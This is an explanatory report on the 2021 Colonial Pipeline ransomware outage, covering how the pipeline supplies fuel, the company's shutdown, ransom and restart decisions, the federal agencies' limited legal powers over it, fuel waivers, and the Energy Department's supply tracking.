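# Federal fuel-supply waivers during the 2021 Colonial Pipeline outage

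## The shutdown and the decisions that stayed with the company

On 7 May 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company, a private firm, found ransomware on its business computers and shut down its entire pipeline, the largest for refined fuel in the United States. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021) identifies this one as DarkSide, a variant that its developers leased to other criminals. Colonial began restarting the line on 12 May and reported normal volumes on 17 May. In the meantime, parts of the Southeast ran short of gasoline.

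Colonial kept control of its system throughout. Its staff shut down the pipeline, its chief executive decided to pay the ransom, and the company decided when to restart pumping. Federal agencies worked mostly on the effects, looking for other ways to get fuel to the places Colonial normally supplies. This is called consequence management, meaning government action on the effects of a failure rather than orders to the operator (the private company that runs the system). Responsibilities are divided the same way in emergencies at AI developers, where a private company also controls the system, and this is part of the reason to look closely at how the division worked in 2021.

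### From refinery to filling station

Colonial's system consists of about 5,500 miles of pipe between Houston, Texas, and Linden, New Jersey, near New York Harbor. It can carry 2.5 million barrels (105 million US gallons) a day, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021). Colonial says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it supplies about 45 percent of all fuel consumed on the East Coast and serves more than 50 million people. The 45 percent is an average for the whole coast, and some states depend on Colonial far more than others.

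Two main lines run from the Gulf Coast to Greensboro, North Carolina. Line 1 carries about 1.5 million barrels of gasoline a day, and Line 2 carries about 1 million barrels a day of distillates, heavier products such as diesel, jet fuel and heating oil. At Greensboro the fuel goes into storage tanks. Some of it stays in North Carolina, and the rest continues north on Line 3 to New York Harbor or on Line 4 to central Maryland. Colonial Pipeline also counts 65 smaller lines branching off the main ones. Some of these take gasoline to Tennessee, southern Georgia and parts of Virginia, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's account of an earlier stoppage.

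Colonial does not own the fuel it carries, the refineries or the filling stations, as its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate a month after the attack. The line is fed by 29 refineries (Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). The companies that own the fuel, known as shippers, choose where it goes, and deliveries normally follow a five-day schedule. Colonial sends different products through the same pipe in batches, one behind another, and keeps the flow turbulent to limit mixing where two batches meet.

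When a batch reaches its destination, the operator diverts it from the line into tanks at a terminal. The system has about 260 of these delivery points. Virginia Places' *Oil Pipelines in Virginia* describes one terminal, at Newington, with 15 tanks that hold a total of 853,000 barrels. Gasoline receives its additives at the terminal. Tank trucks then load the fuel and deliver it to filling stations.

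Each link in this supply chain holds some fuel, so stations do not run dry on the day a pipeline stops. But a station can run out while a nearby terminal still has fuel to sell. Argus Media's *Shut pipeline drains US southeast fuel pumps* (2021) describes this happening in Alabama on 11 May, when a rush of buying caused long lines at terminals that still had fuel.

### Why the Southeast had few other routes

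No refinery between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic makes much transportation fuel, so the Southeast gets most of its supply by pipeline and a smaller amount by sea from the Gulf Coast and abroad. The only sizeable alternative to Colonial that the U.S. Energy Information Administration named was the Products (SE) Pipeline, which runs from the Gulf Coast to Washington, DC. It carries 720,000 barrels a day, less than 30 percent of Colonial's capacity, and already had its own customers before the attack.

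Ships could bring limited cargoes to the deepwater ports at Savannah, Charleston, Wilmington and Norfolk, but the fuel would still have to travel inland, and pipelines exist because they do that cheaply. When reporters asked about rail, Jennifer Granholm, then the secretary of energy, warned that the right rail cars or ports might not exist and concluded that "the pipe is the best way to go" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm*, 2021). She said the shutdown affected about 70 percent of supplies across North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee, Georgia and southern Virginia.

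The Northeast was better placed than the Lower Atlantic states, which had the fewest alternatives to the pipeline. The Northeast has its own refineries and can import from Europe and Canada. It also started with more fuel. On 30 April, a week before the attack, gasoline stocks in New England and the Central Atlantic states stood at 40.8 million barrels, about 1 percent above their five-year average. Stocks in the Lower Atlantic states, which cover most of the area that Colonial's main lines cross, stood at 23.8 million barrels, 9 percent below their five-year average.

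### Stopping, paying and restarting

The attackers had been inside Colonial's business network since 29 April, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022). They got in through an old remote-access account that the company had never closed. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found the ransom note and told the operations supervisor in the control room, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began closing the line at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles were shut down. The supervisor did not need the chief executive's permission, because everyone at Colonial has what Blount calls stop work authority, a standing right to halt operations on safety grounds.

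Colonial said it shut the pipeline down to contain the attack. The ransomware had hit the information technology network, which handles business functions, and the company did not yet know how far it had spread. A separate operational network controls the pumps and valves, and Blount said that shutting everything down was the surest way to keep the malware out of it. At the White House on 10 May, a reporter suggested that Colonial had stopped because it could no longer bill its customers. Officials repeated the company's explanation but declined to discuss the evidence, citing the investigation. Idaho National Laboratory's analysts later noted that nobody had released a technical report on the attack. Blount gave the containment explanation under oath and it is plausible, but it still rests largely on the company's own account.

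The government became involved after the shutdown. Colonial called the FBI on the morning of the attack, and the White House convened an interagency team that night, when the pipeline had already been down for most of a day.

Paying the ransom was also Colonial's choice. "I made the decision to pay," Blount told senators, and said he had kept it as quiet as he could. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of that hearing, puts the ransom at 75 bitcoins, or $4.4 million, of which the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 bitcoins. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency both advise victims against paying. Yet when reporters asked on 10 May what the administration had told Colonial, Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, replied that "typically, that is a private-sector decision"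 and that the administration had offered no further advice. She referred reporters to Colonial on whether it had paid.

Restarting the pipeline took longer than shutting it down. Colonial had shut parts of the system before, including Line 1 for twelve days after a leak in Alabama in September 2016, but never the whole system at once. Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*, a running series of notices, records a gradual restart. By Sunday 9 May some small branch lines were working, but all four main lines were still off, and Colonial said it would restore the full system "only when we believe it is safe to do so." On the evening of 10 May it announced that staff were running Line 4 by hand. This could only be a stopgap, because Line 4 starts at Greensboro and, with Lines 1 and 2 still off, could carry only fuel already in storage.

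By the afternoon of 11 May, Colonial had delivered about 967,000 barrels since the shutdown, to places including Atlanta, Charlotte and Baltimore. At full capacity, the line moves that much in a little over nine hours. The company had also taken in 2 million barrels from refineries to ship when the line restarted.

The federal pipeline safety regulator inspected Colonial's control rooms during 2020 and later alleged a probable failure to plan adequately for manual shutdown and restart. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports proposed penalties of $986,400 for several alleged violations. The findings were preliminary and do not show how many more barrels Colonial could have moved by hand with a better plan, but they bear on how much a government should trust an operator's own preparations.

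Colonial began the full restart at about 5 p.m. on Wednesday 12 May. By 4:40 p.m. the next day it had restarted the entire system and was delivering to every market it serves. Colonial did not report normal volumes until 17 May, though news reports often give 13 May as the return to normal operations. It warned that day that the supply chain would still need time to catch up.

### Why the shortage outlasted the restart

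Fuel in the pipeline moves at about five miles an hour. According to Bloomberg's *N.Y. Must Wait on 5-MPH Gasoline Flow Once Pipeline Is Reopened*, which used the schedule Colonial had sent its shippers, gasoline takes 14 days and 16 hours to get from Houston to New York Harbor, and diesel and jet fuel take about 19 days.

Every market received deliveries within a day of the restart because a stopped pipeline stays full. When the pumps start, new fuel at the Gulf end pushes the whole column forward, and terminals along the way can draw from it as it passes. At five miles an hour a batch covers 120 miles in a day, so almost everything that terminals received on 13 May had been in the pipe, or in tanks beside it, since before the restart. A terminal that had run out of one grade of gasoline still had to wait for a batch of that grade to arrive.

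The larger problem was the fuel that had not been delivered during the outage. The line was down for nearly five and a half days, in which it could have carried about 13.6 million barrels at full capacity. That is an upper bound, since a pipeline does not always run full, but manual deliveries had replaced only a small part of it. Much of the rest had come out of terminal and station tanks. A pipeline running at its usual rate again covers each day's demand, but it refills those tanks only to the extent that it has spare capacity or people buy less than usual.

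Trucks then had to carry the fuel the last few miles to many stations that all needed it at once. On 18 May, six days after the restart began, S&P Global's *Colonial Pipeline's customer communications system back online after experiencing problems* (2021) still reported shortages in several southern areas. The system shippers use to change their orders was also down for most of that day.

### What the federal agencies took on

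On the first Monday of the outage, Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the president's homeland security adviser, told reporters that "Colonial is responsible for safely returning the pipeline to service" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, Homeland Security Advisor*, 2021). She described the federal role as analysing how the shutdown affected fuel deliveries and finding ways to ease any shortfall. Colonial had not asked for federal help with its computers, and officials did not press it to. A day later Granholm, who had spoken several times with Blount, told reporters when Colonial would be in a position to "make the full restart decision." She and the governors she had been talking to wanted the line running, but she spoke of the restart as the company's decision, whatever powers the agencies held over Colonial.

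The Department of Energy led the federal response, because the attack had hit energy supplies. Four measures made up most of it:

- The Department of Energy and its statistical arm, the Energy Information Administration, tracked how much fuel the affected areas had and what might replace the missing deliveries.
- The Environmental Protection Agency issued fuel waivers, which temporarily suspended federal gasoline standards so that more of the available fuel could legally go on sale.
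- The Department of Transportation relaxed its hours-of-service rules, which limit how long truck drivers may drive and work before resting, for drivers carrying fuel to the affected states.
- The Department of Homeland Security granted two waivers of the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves cargo between US ports for American ships.

The last of these came on the night of 12 May, when the department announced the first Jones Act waiver a few hours after Colonial had begun its restart (Psaki, 2021, *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Restart of Colonial Pipeline*).

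The government mainly managed the shutdown's effects, but it also dealt with Colonial directly. Energy officials held several calls a day with the company's executives and helped them judge which markets to supply first. The pipeline safety regulator said it would not penalise Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked the usual qualifications, which made it easier to run the line by hand. These steps supported choices the company had already made. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates how pipelines treat their shippers, was ready to go further and order Colonial to serve the neediest destinations first. But the White House said in *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort to Address Colonial Pipeline* (2021) that a company shipping fuel on the line would have to request the order, and Granholm added that it would apply once the pipeline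 was running again.

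## What federal agencies could order Colonial to do

No federal agency had a clear power to make Colonial restart its pipeline in May 2021. Agencies could keep a dangerous pipeline shut, impose security measures, or decide whose fuel shipped first once the pipeline was running. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government require companies to fill urgent orders first, came closest to a power to order the restart. But it would have been hard to use against a company that said it could not yet run safely.

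### Who made the decisions

At the White House briefing on 11 May, Granholm said that Colonial would be able to decide on a full restart by the close of business the next day. That was Blount's estimate, and Granholm gave no government deadline.

Shortly after midday on 12 May, as filling stations ran dry across the Southeast, a reporter asked Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg whether officials had begun even preliminary talks about running the pipeline themselves if Colonial could not restore it. "I've not heard anything along those lines," he answered, according to the White House transcript. He described a partnership in which the government gave the company regulatory flexibility, technical support and advice. When another reporter asked whether the trouble would be over by the end of the week, he deferred to Colonial's announcements. Colonial began restarting the pipeline about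 five hours later, so the administration never had to say what it would do if the company failed or refused to restore service.

Blount later told senators that, to prepare for the restart, staff had scanned the company's systems for malware and repaired the ones they needed to run the line. They considered running the whole pipeline by hand, but the operations team judged that repairing the computers would be quicker. Meanwhile, they kept the line under pressure so that it could restart sooner, and sent people into the field to read gauges. Because nobody knew at first whether the attack was also physical, employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the line looking for damage. Buttigieg said that safety officials were in touch with Colonial to review its plans, but neither he nor Blount said that the company needed federal approval to restart.

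By June, the investigators Colonial had hired had found no evidence that the attackers reached the network that controls the pumps. But Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that staff had to repair critical systems on the business side to restart the pipeline, so a clean control network was not enough. Billing problems alone do not seem to explain why the line stayed shut. Blount said in the week of 8 June that Colonial was only then restoring seven finance systems, so it had shipped fuel for nearly four weeks without them. He did not say what those systems did, which makes this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

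Colonial was almost as free to decide whether to pay the ransom. Blount testified that he understood the decision to be "solely ours as a private company." He decided on the evening of 7 May to negotiate, and outside negotiators paid the next day. The attackers had first demanded $4.8 million, with the amount set to double later, according to written answers that the U.S. Senate published with the hearing. Colonial spoke to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on 7 May but did not tell them it intended to pay. Colonial said this was because it had not yet decided. Its emergency plan had no guidance on ransoms.

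The only firm limit on paying the ransom was sanctions law, which bars American companies from paying people or groups on the Treasury's sanctions list. Colonial's advisers checked the list, and the FBI told the company on 7 May that the attackers were not on it. The government could therefore advise Colonial against paying but could not forbid it. It is unclear how much the payment helped. Blount said that the attackers' decryption key worked "to some degree," and the written answers call Colonial's own backups critical to its quick recovery.

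### The powers that existed in May 2021

| Power | Law | When an agency can use it | What it can require | During the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC priority order | Interstate Commerce Act, section 1(15) | An emergency needs immediate action | Serving some shipments or destinations first | Ready but not used |
| PHMSA corrective action order | 49 U.S.C. 60112 | A pipeline is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment | Inspections, repairs, limits on use or a shutdown | Not used |
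| PHMSA emergency order | 49 U.S.C. 60117(p) | An unsafe condition or practice creates an imminent hazard | Emergency restrictions and safety measures | Not used |
| TSA security directive | 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2) | Protecting transportation requires immediate action | Security measures | Not used until 27 May, after the restart |
| Defense Production Act priority order | 50 U.S.C. 4511 | An order would promote the national defence | Filling certain orders before others | Not used |

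FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, PHMSA the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, and TSA the Transportation Security Administration.

### Deciding whose fuel goes first

FERC's emergency power comes from the Interstate Commerce Act, a railroad law. Congress repealed and rewrote part of the act in 1978 but kept the text of 1 October 1977 in force for oil pipelines, according to FERC's *Interstate Commerce Act* (2020). Under that text, an oil pipeline is a common carrier and must provide transport on reasonable request, at reasonable rates, without discriminating between shippers. When shippers ask for more space than the line has, the operator divides the available space among them. FERC's *Oil Pipeline Capacity Allocation Issues and Anomalous Conditions* (2022) describes this method, called prorationing.

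Section 1(15) lets FERC give some traffic priority in an emergency. The commission first used this power in February 2014, according to its testimony to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Propane was short in the Midwest and Northeast, and the National Propane Gas Association, a trade group, asked for priority on a pipeline from Texas that also carried other fuels. A day later, FERC ordered the pipeline company, Enterprise, to give propane priority for a week. Enterprise and the association then agreed to a second week, which FERC approved in its *Order Extending Priority Treatment* (2014).

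Nils Nichols, the official who led those talks, said they took three hours (*Testimony of Nils Nichols*, 2014). He estimated that the two weeks of priority yielded roughly 500,000 extra barrels of propane. Colonial carries that much fuel in under five hours at full capacity, so the precedent is small compared with the 2021 outage, but it shows that FERC could act within a day.

The White House had treated a shipper's request as a condition for an order to Colonial, but the statute does not require one. Section 1(15), which the U.S. Supreme Court reproduced in a 1975 railroad case, lets the commission act on a complaint or on its own initiative. In 2014, FERC issued its first order in a separate case while the trade group's petition was still open for comment.

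There was still a good reason to wait for a request. Moving one shipment up the queue moves another down, and shippers know better than FERC which of them can wait. Nichols said the commission had acted so fast in 2014 that it held the talks partly to check that it was not depriving the region of jet fuel and gasoline. Later in 2021, airlines asked for help getting more jet fuel to Reno, Nevada. FERC found that this could disrupt diesel and gasoline shipments, and called a conference of the pipeline's users instead.

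FERC has little control over whether an oil pipeline runs at all. Its *Order Accepting Tariff Filing* (2013) let Enterprise stop carrying jet fuel and distillates between states on its main line, despite protests from airlines, fuel sellers and the Arkansas attorney general. Several objectors cited the duty to carry fuel on reasonable request, and a business group warned of shortages at an air force base. FERC replied that it had no jurisdiction to make an oil pipeline continue a service that the company wanted to cancel entirely, and that the company did not have to justify its choice. FERC cited several precedents, including a 2003 case against Colonial itself. Congress treats natural gas pipelines differently, and Nichols noted that FERC has authority over their abandonment.

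The 2013 decision concerned a permanent cancellation, whereas Colonial's shutdown was temporary. FERC keeps some authority when a pipeline stops serving some destinations but continues to serve others. A shipper might also have argued that a long, unexplained stoppage breached Colonial's duty to carry fuel. But such a complaint could hardly have led to a ruling within six days, and a request for service is hard to call reasonable if meeting it requires running a pipeline whose control systems might be infected.

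Railroads face a stronger regulator than pipelines do. The Surface Transportation Board can step in when a railroad cannot carry its traffic in a way that properly serves the public. It can direct how the railroad handles and routes that traffic, move the traffic to other companies' lines, and require railroads to share facilities. A similar power over pipelines would have achieved little in 2021 because no other pipeline in the Southeast could have taken over Colonial's traffic.

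### Safety orders and a promise not to enforce

PHMSA, the pipeline safety regulator within the Department of Transportation, could give Colonial direct orders on safety grounds. Section 60112 of title 49 of the US Code lets it make an operator inspect, repair or stop using a hazardous pipeline. PHMSA normally has to offer a hearing first, but it can act immediately if delay would probably cause serious harm. A 2016 law also lets it issue emergency orders that can cover many operators. Before issuing one, PHMSA must consider the order's effect on the economy and on continuity of service.

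PHMSA could more easily have used these powers to stop a hasty restart than to speed up a slow one. If Colonial had tried to start pumping with control systems that its staff did not trust, PHMSA could have ordered it to stop. To order a start, PHMSA would have had to argue that the idle pipeline was itself the hazard. The safety statute is about the condition and operation of the pipeline, and any danger to people from a fuel shortage came from empty tanks elsewhere. Blount, for example, said that his concern on the first day was for ambulances and other first responders.

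PHMSA used its discretion to help Colonial instead. Federal rules require operators to use workers qualified for particular safety tasks and to test employees for drugs. PHMSA decided that running parts of the line by hand might take people who did not fully meet these requirements. It told Colonial that it did not intend to penalise breaches of the qualification rules by people working on the response, according to the White House (2021). This applied only in areas where the attack had left Colonial short of resources.

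The promise removed a legal risk for the company. The qualification rules stayed in force, and Colonial remained free to leave any section of the line idle. The promise may also have reduced safety, since it allowed less-qualified people to help run a fuel pipeline without its usual computers. Blount testified that many of those who had once run the line manually had retired or were about to, which may explain why experienced staff were scarce. He thought relaxed rules had helped bring the pipeline back sooner, but he did not say by how much.

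### Security directives

TSA oversees pipeline security. When it needs to act immediately to protect transportation, its administrator can issue a security directive without the usual public comment period. A board of senior officials reviews each directive, which expires after 90 days unless the board ratifies it.

Before the attack, TSA relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews for pipeline cybersecurity. It had offered Colonial a review, but the company put it off. Blount blamed the pandemic and a move to new offices, denied that Colonial had ever refused, and said the review was due at the end of July. He also doubted that it would have found the old remote-access account, because reviewers work from a questionnaire and do not go into the system. He may be right, but TSA still had to wait for a date that suited the company, and the attack happened before the review took place.

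During the outage, TSA could probably have ordered specific precautions, such as a check of the control network before any restart, but it would have needed specialists to judge the results. CISA had those specialists, but it could work with a company only if the company invited it, as Senator Rob Portman pointed out at the hearing. Ordering Colonial to start pumping would have been an odd use of TSA's power, which was designed to protect pipelines from attack.

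### The Defense Production Act and the takeover question

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others. The orders must promote the national defence, which Congress has defined to include protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Presidents have delegated the power over energy supplies to the secretary of energy.

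In theory, the government could have placed a priority order for moving fuel and told Colonial to fill it first. But Colonial said it could not fill such an order. Under the Energy Department's rules, a supplier must reject a priority order it cannot complete by the requested date and say when it could. Colonial would probably have given the same timetable it was already giving Granholm.

The government had used the act in an earlier energy shortage. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, President Clinton ordered natural gas suppliers to keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric. The suppliers had gas but were reluctant to sell it because they feared the utility would not pay. Colonial said it was willing to deliver fuel but could not do so safely, and an order would not have fixed its computer network. The act would have mattered more if evidence had emerged that Colonial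 was staying shut for commercial reasons.

A takeover would have been a much larger step, with no obvious legal basis. In 1952, President Truman told his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A takeover would also have been difficult in practice, because the government would still have needed Colonial's employees to run the line.

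### Whether a power to order a restart would have helped

The best reason for leaving the restart to Colonial was that its employees operated pipelines for a living, and no federal agency had people who did. Colonial's employees had to restart the whole system, much of it without the usual computer readings. In 2014, FERC's whole oil pipeline programme had about 15 employees, who dealt with rates and terms of service. PHMSA had inspectors, but they didn't operate pipelines.

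Safety is also a reason against ordering an earlier restart, though a weaker one than Blount suggested. He told senators that even a one percent chance of infection in the control network had justified shutting the line. But a fuel shortage is dangerous too, and becomes more so as the days pass, so the right decision depended on how likely infection was and how much damage it could do. Colonial and its investigators had most of the evidence on both points, and any official who ordered an earlier restart would have been guessing.

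A company ordered to restart a pipeline under the Defense Production Act might take less care than one making its own decision, because the Act protects companies from paying damages for acts that result from obeying such an order. Without that protection, Colonial could expect to be held liable for a spill, which gave it a reason to be careful. But liability can also make an operator too cautious. Colonial could expect to pay for a leak after a hasty restart, but was much less likely to have to compensate every driver and business that went short of fuel while the pipeline stayed shut.

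This gap between the company's losses and the public's is the main argument for stronger powers, and the hearing produced some evidence for it. Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether Colonial's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy. Blount replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way," but insisted that safety and security came first. Senator Josh Hawley cited reports that the company had paid its owners $670 million in 2018, more than its net income for the year. Blount said the company had spent over $200 million on information technology in five years. When Hawley asked in writing how much of that went to cybersecurity, Colonial gave no separate figure.

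The Colonial outage makes a better case for federal powers to require precautions before an attack than for a power to order a restart after one. Once the line was down, Colonial already had strong reasons to hurry. It earns its money by moving fuel, and it had just paid a ransom in the hope of recovering faster. Before the attack, better security would have cost the company money, while much of the benefit would have gone to others. An agency that could require separate networks and a tested plan for manual operation would probably have done more to shorten the outage than one that could order a restart.

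A harder case is an operator that keeps its pipeline shut for a bad reason while claiming that a restart would be unsafe. In May 2021 the government relied heavily on Colonial for information about the state of its networks. A month after the attack, Senator Jon Ossoff was still asking Blount whether the company would voluntarily share its investigators' findings, and Blount said it would. With the power to examine an operator's systems during the emergency, officials could have checked its claims while its staff kept running the pipeline. Without such a check, they would have had no sound basis for using a stronger power, even if Congress had given them one.

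### What changed after the attack

On 10 May, while the pipeline was still shut, FERC's chairman, Richard Glick, asked the government to consider mandatory cybersecurity standards for pipelines (Glick, 2021, *Chairman Glick and Commissioner Clements Call for Examination of Mandatory Pipeline Cyber Standards*). The electricity grid already had such standards. Soon afterwards, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Richard Glick*, he reminded colleagues that Congress had given FERC authority over the grid's reliability, including its cybersecurity, in 2005.

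TSA could act without waiting for Congress. Its first directive, on 27 May, required operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, and compare their defences with TSA's recommendations. Operators had 12 hours to report an incident, which TSA extended to 24 in 2022. Blount said that Colonial's actions during the attack had matched the new standards almost exactly, but Portman observed that the directive did not yet require any particular defences.

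In July 2021, TSA issued a second directive that required pipeline operators to take specific measures against ransomware, write a contingency and recovery plan, and review the design of their networks. Companies found these requirements too rigid, and in July 2022 TSA switched to setting the results they had to achieve. One of these directly addresses Colonial's problem by requiring operators to separate their networks so that the control systems can keep running safely when an attacker has compromised the business systems. A 2023 revision added regular tests of response plans.

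Directives expire, so TSA has to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it published a proposed rule that would make similar requirements permanent for pipelines and railroads, though the proposal is not binding until TSA issues a final rule. The directives and the proposal are meant to make a full shutdown less likely, and neither gives TSA control over the decision to restart.

PHMSA's penalty case against Colonial relied on a rule, already in force before the attack, that requires operators to test each year whether their internal communications would let them run the pipeline by hand. In its May 2022 notice, PHMSA alleged that Colonial had failed to do this properly and that poor preparation had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown. The proposed penalties came to less than a quarter of the ransom, and Colonial could contest them. Enforcement was also slow, since PHMSA had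 inspected the control rooms before the attack but sent the notice a year after it.

Congress took up incident reporting, which had been disputed at the hearing. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, had told senators that he did not think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not brought it in. Blount said that Colonial would have called CISA itself. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which became law in March 2022, will require the companies it covers to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. The requirement begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA published its proposed version in April 2024.

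Even without such a law, Colonial gave the FBI details of the attackers' bitcoin wallet on the afternoon of 8 May, the day it paid. The company said its cooperation had helped investigators recover most of the bitcoins. The 2022 act would have required Colonial to report to CISA as well, but would still have let the company decide whether to pay.

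## How the Department of Energy tracked fuel supply

Federal agencies could do little to speed up Colonial's restart. The Department of Energy (DOE) led their work to identify where fuel would run short and how else to get it there. It drew on calls with the company, reports from states and fuel sellers, and data from its Energy Information Administration (EIA). The official stock figures were of limited help because EIA collects them weekly, and neither of the two closest readings was taken while the pipeline was down.

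### Why DOE took the lead

The federal plan for cyber incidents provides for a Unified Coordination Group, which brings agencies together to handle a significant attack. The government had formed one after the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers reached many agencies and companies. The Congressional Research Service explained on 11 May that the Colonial attack did not lead to one because it affected only one company. DOE led the response instead because the harm was to energy supplies.

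The number of victims is a poor measure of an attack on a company that supplies 50 million people. But the choice probably made little practical difference, because the White House had already convened its own interagency group. It listed the members as the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense, Transportation and the Treasury, along with FERC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the White House budget office. The group met regularly to assess the effects on fuel supply and energy markets and to discuss what the government could do.

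DOE's role came from Emergency Support Function 12, the energy part of the government's general disaster plan, and gave it no new power over Colonial. A DOE office called CESER carries out this function. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER 2021 Emergency Response Recap* (2021) describes the office's authority as coordinating and responding to hazards facing the energy sector.

DOE more often uses this function for storms and fires. After Hurricane Ida hit Louisiana in August 2021, DOE sent 16 people to emergency centres across the Southeast to assess damage and help with repairs. The damage at Colonial was in a private company's computers, so DOE mostly gathered and analysed information.

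### What DOE learned, and from whom

David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, led the daily calls with Colonial's executives, which started on the first weekend. He had been second in command at the International Energy Agency, which helps governments plan for oil shortages. The calls let officials follow the repairs and tell the company what help was available.

No single company could tell DOE how much fuel was left across the Southeast. Colonial could report which of its lines were working, but it did not own the fuel in its customers' tanks. More than 250 shippers and 270 terminal companies used the system, according to CISA's *National Critical Functions Assessment* (2021).

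The department got some of its information from governors' offices and fuel retailers. On 11 May Granholm said that officials had spoken to several governors' offices on each of the past two days, and that the governors were worried about reports of stations running out of fuel. EIA supplied background data on how much fuel each region held, how much it normally used and which other routes served it.

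DOE's clearest warning was its estimate, cited in CISA's 10 May assessment, that a shutdown lasting beyond 12 May would have widespread effects on supply in the Southeast and Central Atlantic. The assessment doesn't explain how DOE arrived at that date, but the date is consistent with normal delivery schedules. Companies usually replenish gasoline stocks every five to six days, so a terminal that took its last delivery on 7 May would have expected another on 12 or 13 May.

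DOE's forecast may have been roughly right about the terminals, but panic buying emptied stations first, as it did in Alabama. CISA had warned that such buying could make shortages worse, without estimating by how much. On 11 May RaceTrac, a chain with more than 750 stores, told Argus Media that it might temporarily run out of fuel at some locations in four states. The Central Atlantic half of the forecast was never tested, because Colonial began its restart on 12 May.

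Federal analysts also identified the places most at risk. Nashville usually receives some fuel by barge on the Cumberland River, but a lock closure had restricted that traffic and left Colonial as the city's only source. Raleigh, the Hampton Roads area of Virginia and southwestern Georgia also depended heavily on the pipeline. Colonial directly served seven airports, including Atlanta's, and airports generally keep only three to five days' worth of jet fuel on hand.

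### How much fuel other routes had to replace

Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia together bought about 1.19 million barrels of gasoline a day in March 2021, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Prime supplier sales volumes of motor gasoline by grade*. Colonial supplied more than 70 percent of these states' transportation fuel, according to CISA. If that share held for gasoline, the five states lost roughly 835,000 barrels a day, or 4.6 million over the whole outage, before counting the fuel Colonial delivered manually.

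No alternative could carry that much fuel at short notice. The Products (SE) Pipeline, which CISA calls by its older name, Plantation, was already running at or near capacity. Trucks could collect fuel directly from Gulf Coast refineries, but CISA was concerned about finding enough drivers licensed to haul it.

Ships could carry far more than trucks, but only to the coast. The IEA's *Colonial pipeline outage in the United States underscores risks to energy supplies* put barge and tanker shipments to the southern part of the East Coast at no more than about 800,000 barrels a day. Florida, which gets most of its fuel by sea, buys about 500,000 barrels of gasoline a day, which meant that much of the shipped fuel already had buyers. Cargoes from Europe would take at least ten days to arrive.

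Rail was the least certain option. The Federal Railroad Administration asked rail companies across the country whether they could move fuel inland from the ports. The analysis was still under way on 11 May, the day before Colonial began restarting.

Other agencies drew on DOE's analysis when deciding on waivers. DOE worked with EPA to establish that fuel supplies were in the "extreme and unusual" state that a fuel waiver requires, and it studied shipping at the same time as the Department of Transportation surveyed American vessels. Agencies had to make some decisions before good data was available. When the Department of Transportation relaxed its limits on truck drivers on 9 May, EIA's latest published stock figures were nine days old.

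### What the weekly figures missed

The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes weekly figures each Wednesday for fuel stocks as of the previous Friday. The 12 May release covered the morning of 7 May, which EIA treated as just before the outage. The next covered 14 May, a day after Colonial had resumed deliveries to every market. EIA said on 11 May that the effects of the outage might not appear until 19 May, which turned out to be a week after the restart. Its monthly forecast, also published on 11 May, did not account for the outage because, as S&P Global reported, EIA had completed it beforehand.

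The Southeast had slightly more gasoline at the start of the outage than officials first knew. Stocks in the Lower Atlantic states, which run from Virginia and West Virginia to Florida, rose from 23.8 million barrels on 30 April to 24.6 million on 7 May, still 7 percent below the five-year average, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Average US retail gasoline price exceeds $3/gal for first time* (2021). New England and the Central Atlantic together held 40.0 million barrels, about the normal amount.

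The brokers Platt and McElroy (2021), in *DOE Weekly Crude Oil Summary*, tabulated EIA's figures for the wider regions:

| Gasoline stocks, million barrels | 30 April | 7 May | 14 May | Change, 7 to 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast | 64.6 | 64.6 | 60.0 | −4.6 |
| Midwest | 47.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | −1.7 |
| Gulf Coast | 85.7 | 85.7 | 91.4 | +5.7 |
| United States | 235.8 | 236.2 | 234.2 | −2.0 |

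National gasoline stocks fell by less than 1 percent. Gasoline had built up on the Gulf Coast, where Colonial's line begins, while East Coast companies drew down their tanks. This supports Granholm's statement to reporters on 11 May that the country had enough gasoline but had to get it to the right places. The East Coast's loss also matches the rough estimate of 4.6 million barrels for the five states, though partly by luck, because Tennessee's stocks count towards the Midwest and drivers were buying more than usual.

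Some shortages were not visible in the regional figures. These figures include Alabama in the Gulf Coast region, where fuel stocks were rising while Alabama's stations ran out.

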